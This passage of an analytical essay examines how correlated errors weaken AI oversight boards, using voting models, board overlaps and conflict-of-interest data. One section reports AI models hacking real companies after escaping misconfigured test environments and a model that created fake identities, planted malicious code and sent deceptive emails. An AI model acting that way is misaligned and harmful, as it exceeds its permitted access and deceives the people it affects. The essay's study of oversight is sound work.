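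These figures are correlations between forecasts, which can be high just because all the forecasts track the actual outcome. They don't measure how closely the errors are correlated. Hogarth (1978) avoided this problem by working out how strongly the average forecast would correlate with the outcome. This equals a typical individual's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the square root of the same expression, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between forecasts. For the 13 people at *Time*, the expression comes to 1.6, so averaging their forecasts would have made the correlation with the outcome only about 26% stronger than a typical individual's.

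Researchers can measure correlated errors directly when they know the right answers, as they do in tests of language models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine such models, which made their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so even their unanimous agreement was worth only 3.51 independent votes.

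People's errors might be more or less correlated than those of language models, so these figures are not estimates for a human board. Also, when members vote yes or no, the effective number measures how much the share of correct votes varies from case to case, but not how often that share falls below one half, making the majority wrong.

### The error floor for majority votes

To calculate a majority's accuracy, we need to make a further assumption about how the votes depend on each other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a common-factor model, in which each case is more or less misleading for everyone. Each member has an unobserved score:

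*Z* = √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × ε

*W* is the same for all members and represents how misleading the case is, while ε is the member's own error and is independent of everyone else's. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A member votes correctly if *Z* is below Φ⁻¹(*p*), a cutoff chosen so that each member is right with probability *p*. Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The latent correlation, ρ, is the correlation between members' scores.

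On a very large board, about half of the members have a personal error below zero and half above it, so the member in the middle has a score of √ρ × *W*. The majority is right if this middle member is right, which happens when *W* is below Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ. The chance of a wrong decision therefore never falls below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

For example, suppose each member has a competence of 0.7 and the latent correlation is 0.3. Dividing Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.524 by √0.3 = 0.548 gives 0.957, and a standard normal variable falls below 0.957 with probability 83.1%. Even a very large board would therefore be wrong in about 17% of cases. Five members with the same competence but independent errors would do about as well, since they would be right 83.7% of the time.

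Most of the possible improvement comes from the first members added. In this model, a single member is right 70% of the time, a board of five about 77%, a board of 21 about 81% and a board of 41 about 82%. Going from 21 to 41 members adds less than one percentage point.

The ceiling depends heavily on both competence and correlation. The next table shows the accuracy of a board with an unlimited number of members at different levels of each.

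| Competence | Latent correlation 0.1 | Latent correlation 0.3 | Latent correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 78.8% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| 0.7 | 95.1% | 83.1% | 75.1% |
| 0.8 | 99.6% | 93.8% | 86.1% |

At a latent correlation of 0.3, raising every member's competence from 0.7 to 0.8 improves a board's decisions more than adding any number of members. Five members with a competence of 0.8 would decide correctly more often than an unlimited number with a competence of 0.7.

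Li and Hai estimated latent correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. The correlation averaged about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. If every model were right 80% of the time, adding more voters could not reduce the error rate below 21% to 90% of a single model's, depending on where the correlation fell in the range they measured.

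Latent correlation and vote correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two members' being right or wrong, are on different scales. At a competence of 0.7, a latent correlation of 0.3 produces a vote correlation of only about 0.18. Someone who measures a vote correlation of 0.3 and uses it as the latent correlation in the formula for the error floor will underestimate the floor, because the matching latent correlation is nearly 0.5.

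The floor can also differ between false approvals and false refusals. Suppose members judge acceptable models correctly 90% of the time, with a latent correlation of 0.3, but judge dangerous models correctly only 70% of the time, with a latent correlation of 0.6. A very large board would wrongly refuse about 1% of the acceptable models and wrongly approve about 25% of the dangerous ones. If dangerous models are rare, the board's overall accuracy would be very high despite these wrong approvals.

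### Members who follow the same source

In the common-factor model, extra members help less and less but never do harm. They can do harm in the opinion-leader model, which Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989. An opinion leader is a source outside the board that influences everyone on it, such as a respected scientist or a test report. On each case, each member adopts the source's answer with probability π and otherwise judges independently. In the simplest version, the source is as likely to be right as each member, so following it doesn't change any individual's accuracy.

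*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) models members who each follow a shared source with probability π and otherwise judge the case themselves, correctly with probability *p*. If the source is right, a member votes correctly with probability *p* + π(1 − *p*). If the source is wrong, a member votes correctly only by ignoring it and judging the case well, which has probability *p*(1 − π). The correlation between two members' votes is exactly π², because their votes are linked only when both follow the source. If members follow it half the time, the correlation is 0.25.

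With a competence of 0.7 and π = 0.5, each member is right 85% of the time when the source is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. The board's accuracy is therefore

0.7 × P(*n*, 0.85) + 0.3 × P(*n*, 0.35)

where P(*n*, *p*) is the accuracy that Condorcet's formula gives for independent members. For five members, P(5, 0.85) is 0.973 and P(5, 0.35) is 0.235, so the board is right 75.2% of the time.

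| Members | No source | Follow the source 20% of the time | Follow the source 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 91.0% | 72.3% |
| 41 | 99.6% | 93.4% | 70.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |

In the last column, the board of 41 is worse than the board of five and barely better than one person. When the source is right, the board of 41 gets almost no cases wrong, while the board of five gets about 3% wrong. But when the source is wrong, the board of five overrules it 24% of the time and the board of 41 only 2% of the time. This is because most members of a small group will sometimes ignore the source by chance, which hardly ever happens in a large group.

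The middle column looks completely different because members there follow the source less often than a certain threshold. A very large board can correct the source's mistakes only if each member is still more likely right than wrong when the source is wrong. This requires *p*(1 − π) > 1/2, which we can rearrange as

π < 1 − 1/(2*p*)

For members with a competence of 0.7, the threshold is about 0.286. Below it, the board's accuracy slowly approaches 100% as the board grows. Above it, a very large board repeats the source's answer, so it is right only as often as the source is. The threshold is only 0.167 for members with a competence of 0.6, and it stays below 0.5 even for nearly perfect members. At a competence of 0.7, the threshold corresponds to a vote correlation of 0.286², or about 0.08, so a correlation that looks negligible can be enough to stop a large board from improving on its source.

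Karge credits Goodin and Spiekermann with identifying this threshold and with allowing the source's competence to differ from the members'. A source more accurate than the members can improve the board's decisions. If the source is right 90% of the time, and members who would be right 70% of the time alone follow it in half of all cases, a board of five is right about 90% of the time, compared with 83.7% without the source. So it can make sense for everyone to read the same excellent report, even though their errors become correlated. The danger is that a large board whose members rely heavily on the report will be no more accurate than the report. *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2026) reports that Mulligan (2024) studied a leader whose influence makes voters both more competent and more alike, and found that unlimited influence was never optimal.

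### Why the correlation between pairs doesn't settle the matter

The common-factor and opinion-leader models can predict very different accuracy for boards with the same member competence and vote correlation. Suppose members have a competence of 0.7 and a vote correlation of 0.18. In the common-factor model, a 41-member board is right about 82% of the time. In the opinion-leader model, where this correlation means that members follow the source in about 43% of cases, the board is right about 73% of the time. Someone who measured only each member's accuracy and the pairwise correlations could not tell which figure was correct.

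This problem already arises with three members. The table describes two invented boards over 100 cases.

| Outcome | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| All three members right | 28 cases | 37 cases |
| Exactly two right | 63 cases | 36 cases |
| Exactly one right | None | 27 cases |
| All three wrong | 9 cases | None |
| Majority right | 91 cases | 73 cases |

On both boards, each member is right in 70 of 100 cases, and any two members are both right in 49, as if their errors were independent (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The vote correlation between every pair is zero. But Board A decides correctly in 91 cases and Board B in only 73, a difference that shows up only when all three members are considered together. When members of Board A err, either one errs alone and is outvoted, or all three err together. On Board B, two members often err together, which is enough to lose a vote of three.

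Statisticians call these patterns among three or more members higher-order correlations. Kaniovski and Zaigraev assume that they are zero and that every pair has the same vote correlation, *c*. They obtain a formula for the majority's accuracy, which we can write as

P(*n*, *p*) − ½ × (*n* − 1) × *c* × (*p* − ½) × P′(*n*, *p*)

where P′(*n*, *p*) is the rate at which the accuracy of an independent board rises as its members become more competent. For five members with a competence of 0.6, independent errors would give an accuracy of 68.3%. A vote correlation of 0.25 takes off 8.6 percentage points, leaving 59.6%, so the five together do slightly worse than one of them alone. Kaniovski and Zaigraev note that this can happen when competence is low and correlation is high, and that enlarging such a jury can make it worse.

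The formula assumes that the higher-order correlations are zero, which limits the cases it can cover. In a group of 41, for example, the correlation between every pair can be at most 0.05, because a higher value would make some probabilities negative. The formula therefore suits small committees with modest correlation better than a large panel whose members have all read the same report.

A single measured correlation would therefore be a weak basis for predicting an oversight board's accuracy. Counting how often most of the members were wrong together would be more useful, although this requires many cases with known answers.

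### Can a very large board still be almost certain?

Theorems differ on whether a large group can be almost certain to be right when its members' errors are correlated. Their conclusions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how widely a common cause of error affects members.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in detail, starts from the difficulty that Condorcet's two assumptions, that members err independently and that each is right more often than not, seldom hold together. Members may well be right more often than not across all cases, but common causes, such as the same misleading report, keep their errors from being independent. Their errors may be independent if we look only at cases with the same common causes, but in those cases members may be wrong more often than right.

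Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore let competence vary with the circumstances. They call circumstances truth-conducive if each member is more likely right than wrong, misleading if each member is more likely wrong than right, and neutral if the chances are equal. Given the circumstances, members err independently. A very large group is then right whenever the circumstances are truth-conducive and wrong whenever they are misleading, so its accuracy approaches

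chance of truth-conducive circumstances + ½ × chance of neutral circumstances

This explains the limits in the earlier models. As the board that relies on the laboratory grows, its accuracy approaches 80%, because 80% of the reports are sound. When members follow an equally competent source half the time, the limit is 70%, the share of cases in which the source is right. In the common-factor model, the limit is 83.1%, the share of cases that do not mislead most members. A large board can correct its members' individual mistakes, but it cannot make up for evidence that misleads most of them.

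Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more hopeful result. For a yes-or-no question, his theorem says that a large group's majority will almost certainly be right if two main conditions hold. Each member must be more likely right than wrong by some fixed margin, and the average covariance between members' errors must shrink toward zero as the group grows. (Covariance is correlation before we adjust for how much each vote varies. For members of equal competence, the two shrink together.)

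The reason is fairly simple. If members have the same competence and their average vote correlation is *c*, the share of correct votes has an average of *p* and a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *c*)

As the group grows, 1/*n* shrinks toward zero. If *c* does too, the share of correct votes approaches *p*, which is above one half, so the majority is right.

A board can become more accurate as it grows even if some members are very closely linked. Suppose it consists of five-person delegations whose members always vote together, and different delegations err independently. A board of 45 then amounts to nine independent voters. If each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. Adding delegations until the board has 205 members raises the number of independent voters to 41 and the majority's accuracy to 99.6%. Each new member is linked to only four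 others, so the average correlation between members falls from about 0.09 to 0.02. Pivato shows that the same holds in social networks where people's errors are correlated only with their neighbours' errors, as long as the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the network.

But when every member reads the same report, each newcomer's errors are correlated with those of every existing member, so the average correlation stays about the same no matter how large the board becomes. Pivato's conditions then fail, and Dietrich and Spiekermann's limit is the better guide. Pivato also cites Dietrich and List (2004), who showed that a huge group cannot be more reliable than the few sources all its members rely on.

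Pivato's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the opinion-leader model, members who follow the source 20% of the time have a vote correlation of 0.04 at every board size, yet a large enough board is almost certainly right, because each member is more likely to be right than wrong even when the source is wrong. The accuracy of a very large board therefore depends on whether, and how often, a common cause makes its typical member more likely to be wrong than right. Few real boards are large enough for these limiting results to hold exactly, but a panel of 40 can come close.

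### When smaller boards do best

In Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, accuracy rises steadily toward its limit as a board grows, but in the opinion-leader model a board of five was more accurate than a board of 41. The theorem rules out such reversals by assuming a tendency to competence, which means that members' competence is at least as likely to be a given amount above one half as the same amount below it. If members are right 35% of the time in some cases, they must be right 65% of the time in at least as many others.

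The opinion-leader example breaks this rule. Members are right 85% of the time in some cases and 35% of the time in the rest, with no cases at 65%. A small board already decides nearly all the 85% cases correctly, so a larger board can gain little there. It can lose much more in the 35% cases, where a small board still gets some decisions right by luck. If there were enough cases in which members were right 65% of the time, a larger board's gains in those cases would at least offset its losses.

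Biologists have found the same effect in models of animal groups. In a model that Kao and Couzin published in 2014, animals use two cues to choose between options. One cue gives every animal the same information, while each animal samples the other independently, according to *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a later study of this kind of model. Accuracy at first rises with group size, as the animals pool their independent samples. In larger groups, the shared cue increasingly dominates the decision, and accuracy falls.

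If each animal follows either the shared cue or an independent one at random, the shared cue has exactly the same effect as the opinion leader. A smaller group does better because the independent information sometimes determines its decision by chance. But if the shared cue is much more reliable than anything the animals can find out separately, they lose little when it dominates.

Human groups may have an optimal size if they face a mixture of easy and hard cases, even without a source that everyone copies. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* (2018), Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematical analysis to study groups that decide such cases by majority. Most tasks are easy, meaning the average person is right more often than not, but on the hard ones most people are wrong. Examples of hard tasks in the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's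 *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), include elections with surprising outcomes and sudden turns in financial trends. Moderate-sized groups often had the highest average accuracy. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven randomly selected members.

A larger board can be less accurate than a smaller one when its members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose eight cases in ten are easy, and each member gets them right 90% of the time. The other two are hard, and each member gets them right 40% of the time. One member is right in 80% of all cases. A board that decides by majority vote is right in 85.7% with five members, 85.6% with seven, 83.5% with 21 and 81.9% with 41. Going from five members to 41 adds 0.7 percentage points to overall accuracy through the easy cases, where the smaller board was already right 99%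 of the time, and takes away 4.4 points through the hard ones.

The small board's advantage depends on how often members get the easy cases right. If they do so only 70% of the time, a five-member board is right in 73% of all cases and a 41-member board in about 82%. The larger board still does badly on the hard cases, but members now make many more mistakes on the easy ones, and a larger board corrects more of them. Five to seven members is therefore not always the best size, and a board that doesn't know its own mix of easy and hard cases cannot calculate its best size from these models.

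Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to maximise. If the hard cases are the dangerous models, even a board of the size that gives the best average accuracy would approve most of them. To reject more of them, members would need evidence that makes them more likely to be right than wrong about a dangerous model. Adding members would then improve the board's decisions on these models instead of worsening them.

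## Where do shared mistakes come from?

Adding members does little to improve a board's decisions if one cause misleads most of the members. On an AI board, that cause might be the members' training, the test results they receive, their expectations about AI or the AI tools they consult. Any of these can lead honest and careful people to make the same mistake.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how strongly members' errors correlate on a real AI board. To detect a vote correlation of 0.3 reliably, a researcher would need two members' individual votes on about 85 cases with known answers. A board that reviews four models a year would take more than 20 years to reach that number. The evidence on AI boards is therefore indirect. It shows what members have in common, but not how often this leads them to the same wrong answer.

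### What makes two experts agree

Broomell and Budescu modelled why experts' judgements are correlated, which helps to separate the effect of shared training from that of shared evidence. In their model, every expert sees the same *n* pieces of information, gives each piece a weight and adds them up, with some random error:

judgement = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ + error

The *c*'s are the pieces of information, such as an AI model's scores on *n* safety tests. The *w*'s are the weights, which add up to 1.

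Two experts' judgements correlate more closely when there are more pieces of information, when those pieces correlate with one another, and when the experts weight them similarly. The correlation is weaker when each expert concentrates on a few pieces or makes larger random errors. Training probably affects this correlation mainly through the weights, because it teaches people which results to take seriously.

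If two experts are equally consistent and equally selective, we can write the correlation between their judgements as

(*r* + (1 − *r*)*S*) / ((*r* + (1 − *r*)*Q*)(1 + δ))

Here *r* is the correlation between any two pieces of information. *S* measures how much two experts' weights overlap, and is the sum, over all pieces, of one expert's weight times the other's. *Q* is the sum of one expert's squared weights, and δ is the variance of the random error divided by the variance of the judgement without it.

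Suppose two board members judge how dangerous a model is from five test results, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two results. Each member gives a weight of 5/15 to the result they consider most important, 4/15 to the next, and so on down to 1/15, and δ is 1/9. The table compares members who rank the results in the same order, members whose rankings are unrelated, and members who each rely on a single result that the other ignores.

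| How the two members use the results | *S* | *Q* | Correlation between judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order of importance | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated orders of importance | 0.200 | 0.244 | 0.84 |
| One result each, with no overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

Recruiting someone who relies on separate evidence would make this board's judgements much less alike, although a member who looks at only one result may also be a poorer judge. A new member with different priorities would have little effect as long as everyone still reads the same five results.

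Broomell and Budescu reached a similar but more general conclusion. Over most of the values they considered realistic, experts' agreement depended more on the correlation between the pieces of information than on how similarly the experts weighted them. They advise people choosing experts to consider above all whether the experts use overlapping information.

Another test of the model used 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. The experts were in four groups, each given a different set of statistics. The average correlation between two people's estimates ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 across the groups, and the model's predictions were off by 0.08 at most. The group with the most closely correlated statistics agreed most, and the group with the least correlated ones agreed least. Of the two groups in between, the one with the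 less correlated statistics agreed more, so the information people received did not fully explain how much they agreed. Each group had only about four people, so the test is suggestive at best.

These correlations are between judgements, not errors, so some of the agreement may just reflect accuracy. To check how much, Broomell and Budescu calculated the lowest correlation that a given level of accuracy would allow. Their model's correlations were at least halfway from that minimum to a perfect 1, so accuracy alone seems unlikely to explain most agreement between experts.

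### Shared backgrounds and overlapping membership

Members' training can still matter when evidence is thin, because they then have to rely on learned habits and assumptions. It may also determine which evidence they think to ask for. Public documents list members' professions and other posts, but we can only guess at their habits from this information.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is the clearest example of one person serving on several AI bodies. In January 2026, he joined Anthropic's Trust, and LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design, announced him as a director (LawZero, 2026). He had also co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, according to CIOL. If he misjudged how dangerous an AI capability was, the mistake could affect the choice of Anthropic's directors, LawZero's strategy and California's policy.

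But this overlap connects the two bodies only weakly. Cuéllar is one of five intended trustees and was one of six directors on LawZero's initial list, so he cannot decide anything alone on either body. He might also help by passing on a warning from one organisation that colleagues at the other had missed. The overlap would be more worrying if several people served on both bodies, or if the other members tended to defer to him.

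Deference may be a bigger problem within a single board. LawZero's directors look varied by profession. Four are a historian, a former judge, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce and the founder of the Nike Foundation. The other two have ties to Mila, the research institute where LawZero began. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, founded Mila, and Valérie Pisano, whose career has been in management, runs it.

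The other five directors might reasonably rely on Bengio, the board's only AI researcher, on technical questions such as whether a test can detect deception. The board would then have six votes but little more than one technical judgement. This is the opinion-leader model, with a fellow director as the leader. LawZero's announcement doesn't show whether the directors behave this way, and their professions alone can't show it either. They may well use their separate experience on other questions, such as whether a partner is trustworthy.

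Anthropic's Trust could become more uniform because sitting trustees choose their successors, and people often look for candidates among those they know. The 2026 appointments do not clearly fit this pattern. The two founding trustees who left that January were Kanika Bahl, who led the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism. The new trustees that year were a former judge and an astrophysicist.

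The overlap between boards is much greater at OpenAI, where the OpenAI Foundation appoints the operating company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Sam Altman. Only one Foundation director, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had no vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy. The other seven on the list therefore served on both the company's board and the Foundation board that supervises it.

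Later appointments kept most of this overlap. The OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the Foundation.

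Suppose the company's board wrongly approves 10 of 100 dangerous releases. If the Foundation's board were equally reliable but erred independently, it would also approve about one of those 10 and could stop the other nine. If the same people voted the same way on both boards, the second vote would stop none of them. Directors might reconsider when acting for the Foundation, because its duties are different, but they would still have the same knowledge and remember having already approved the release.

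The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is a partly separate check on the company's board. Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Christiano, a member, have no vote on that board, so they don't have to review their own votes. According to Inside Philanthropy, at least one other committee member did have a vote there. Kolter and Christiano also attend the board's meetings, so they may hear the same presentations as the directors whose decisions they review.

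### Evidence from the same tester

Board members rarely run tests themselves. They depend on documents from the developer, and the developer may depend on a contractor. In 2026, four developers found that the same contractor's mistake had affected their tests.

The contractor was Irregular, a security firm that measures how well AI models can hack. In its tests, models attacked a fictional company in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The developers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular mistakenly left the environment connected, and in one scenario the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Models from all four developers broke into real systems.

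| Developer | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations; one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Anthropic reviewed its test records and reported the incidents on 30 July |
| OpenAI | Compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target | OpenAI acknowledged the incident by early August |
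| Meta | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service | Meta announced it in early August |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google confirmed it in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

The contractor Irregular told The Record that the AI hacking incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether it had affected other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). CTV News reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's case came to light six weeks later, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributed it to the same contractor. These incidents were separate from the July attack on Hugging Face.

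The containment fault might have distorted some of Irregular's scores, because a model that finds a real company's password online has not solved the puzzle the testers set, but it doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. The incidents do show that one contractor's mistake can affect several leading developers at once. If a similar fault had made models look harmless, each developer's board could have received the same false reassurance.

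Suppose a contractor's test has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If four developers hire different contractors whose faults are independent, the chance that all four reports are faulty is 1 in 10,000. If they share a contractor and the fault affects all its clients, the chance is 1 in 10. A board that sees only its own developer's report faces a 10% chance of a faulty report either way. Sharing a contractor mainly harms people who compare developers, such as the members of the UN or EU panel, because they may mistake four matching reports for four separate confirmations.

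Sharing a contractor also has advantages. With separate contractors, at least one of the four reports is faulty about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a single contractor. A shared contractor may learn from each client's tests, and it needs to repair a fault only once. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

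Developers also influence what boards know by deciding what to disclose. Irregular told Google about the May incidents in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google informed the affected companies and federal authorities, but saw no need to tell the public because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it detected that a system was real. An outside panel that relied on published documents in August would have counted three affected developers instead of four.

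A second source of evidence can expose such gaps. Irregular stressed that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", but The Record pointed out that Anthropic had described its model as going to "extensive lengths" in one attack. Board members who read both accounts would have reason to ask for the underlying records. Around the same time, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on its own test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, in which it deliberately allowed internet access. The model created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. A board that had seen only Irregular's results would not have known about this behaviour.

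Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company found the incidents by searching its own test records. It then hired METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR. METR can correct Anthropic's interpretation of the records, but both could miss something the records leave out, although interviews with employees might reveal it.

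Boards can also request more evidence before they vote. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that the Safety and Security Committee had often done so, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Such requests are most useful when the new evidence comes from a test that uses a different method or from a different organisation, because a longer report on the same test is still affected by any fault in that test.

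### Shared expectations about progress

Some of a board's decisions depend on facts that nobody can test yet. To decide how strong a developer's security should be, or how soon to review a model again, members have to estimate how capable models will be in a year. If they all expect progress to be slower than it is, they will tend to make the same false approvals.

Averaging members' forecasts doesn't cancel out an error they all make in the same direction. Suppose three members expect the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete to double every seven, eight and nine months, but it doubles every four. The members predict that task length will grow over a year by factors of 3.3, 2.8 and 2.5, but it grows by a factor of 8. Even the highest forecast is less than half the true figure, though the members' disagreement might reassure them that they have considered a range of views. Adding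 ten members with similar views would leave the average forecast at about 3.

The members' shared expectations could also lead them to err in the opposite direction. If task length doubled only every 16 months, it would grow by a factor of 1.7, and all three forecasts would be too high. The board might then refuse a model because its members expected attackers to gain tools that they did not get.

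Board members seldom publish their expectations, but Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's Foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His main reason was that AI systems might soon automate AI research, which could speed up further progress.

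OpenAI had predicted that AI might be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought the timing was much less certain and could easily be anywhere from several months to several years. If other members of the committee that oversees OpenAI simply adopted the company's forecast, they would all share any error in it. A wide range like Christiano's offers some protection because it encourages members to ask whether a safeguard would be adequate on both the shortest and longest timelines.

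One member's statement doesn't show what the others expect, and Christiano may be an outlier. Comparing members' dated forecasts of test results could show whether they share a bias. Many of these forecasts could be checked within months, so a common error would show up much sooner than it would in votes on releases.

### Advice from AI systems

Board members may ask a language model to summarise a long test report or to look for weaknesses in a safety case. If they all use the same model, it can mislead them all, as any other shared source can. Using models from different companies may not solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

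Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the other, run by Stanford University, had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. On the Stanford leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

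Using models from different companies did little to prevent shared mistakes. On the Stanford leaderboard, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, models from the same company gave matching wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. If every board member picked one of the best available assistants, their remaining mistakes might therefore be especially alike. The best assistants could still be the right choice, because they make fewer mistakes.

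These percentages do not translate directly into a correlation between votes. Two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. The correlation between yes-or-no votes therefore depends on how often both models are wrong on the same case.

More recent results suggest that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Fifteen models with independent errors would reach 95% even if each were right only 70% of the time, so correlated errors are a likely reason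 for the shortfall.

Similar errors also make it risky to use one AI model to check another. Kim and colleagues used a model instead of the official answer key to grade other models' answers. It scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a board asked an AI assistant to check an AI-written safety report, the assistant could likewise miss errors that it would have made itself.

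All of these findings concern language models, and the mistakes of people who take their advice could be less correlated, because people can ignore an assistant or notice when its answer makes no sense. Experiments on human users give some idea of how readily people follow an assistant's advice, although none of those below involved oversight boards.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions about income, reoffending and dating, then saw the predictions of a panel of AI systems and could revise their own. With three AIs, accuracy improved in most conditions, whether or not the AIs agreed. With five, people did well when the AIs were unanimous, because those predictions were highly accurate and people followed them. A near-even split seemed to leave people uncertain and made the advice less useful.

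Following a unanimous panel makes sense when the panel is usually right. But if several AIs agree because they share a mistake, people who treat their agreement as strong evidence will repeat the mistake. The experiment's accuracy figures do not show whether people's remaining errors became more alike. Finding out would require comparing which cases different people got wrong before and after the advice.

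The evidence of growing similarity is more direct in creative work. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reported in 2025 that ChatGPT reduces the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, found that language models' answers to creative tasks are much more alike than people's. Brainstorming has no single correct answer, so these results don't establish that AI advice makes people's factual errors more alike. They may be more relevant when board members think of ways a model could cause harm, since members who start from an assistant's list may overlook the same danger.

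A board could avoid some shared mistakes by treating the AI's answer as a separate judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining human and AI judgements made independently, instead of showing people the AI's answer first. The opinion-leader model illustrates how seeing that answer first can make a board less accurate. Suppose five members would each be right 70% of the time alone, and an assistant is right 80% of the time. Without the assistant, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If each member sees the assistant's answer and adopts it in half of all cases, each member's accuracy rises to 75%, but the majority's falls to 82.6%.

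With the advice, each member is right more often but the board is right slightly less often, because members now tend to be wrong on the same cases. If the assistant replaced one of the five members and the other four voted without seeing its answer, the majority would be right 86.3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of the members' errors, which would not hold if the assistant and the members had all read the same faulty test report. It also assumes that members follow the assistant at random. Members who could tell when it was likely to be wrong would gain more from its advice.

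## How do members' interests affect their votes?

Members' interests can push their votes in one direction, which is a separate source of error from relying on the same faulty report. A member whose grants, career or seat depends on a developer may need less persuading to approve its models. A member who gains little from reading a long file may not read it, and a member who cares only about the final decision may have a reason to vote against her own evidence.

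A larger board does not cancel a bias that its members share. If members with ties to industry each refuse 45% of dangerous models, and their errors are otherwise independent, a board of five such members would refuse 41% of these models, and a board of 41 would refuse 26%.

### Evidence from drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether new drugs are safe and effective. Like members of an AI board, these experts judge products partly on information from the companies that want to sell them. The FDA can ignore their advice but follows it fully 84% of the time, according to *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024).

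Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, studied 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant disclosed a financial conflict of interest, such as consulting fees or shares in an affected company. The researchers recounted the votes on specific drugs without the people who had conflicts. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four, but the outcome did not change at any meeting.

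The changes in margin probably overstate the bias, because many of the votes were unanimous. Excluding three members with conflicts from a 12–0 vote cuts the margin from 12 to 9, even if all three judged the drug impartially.

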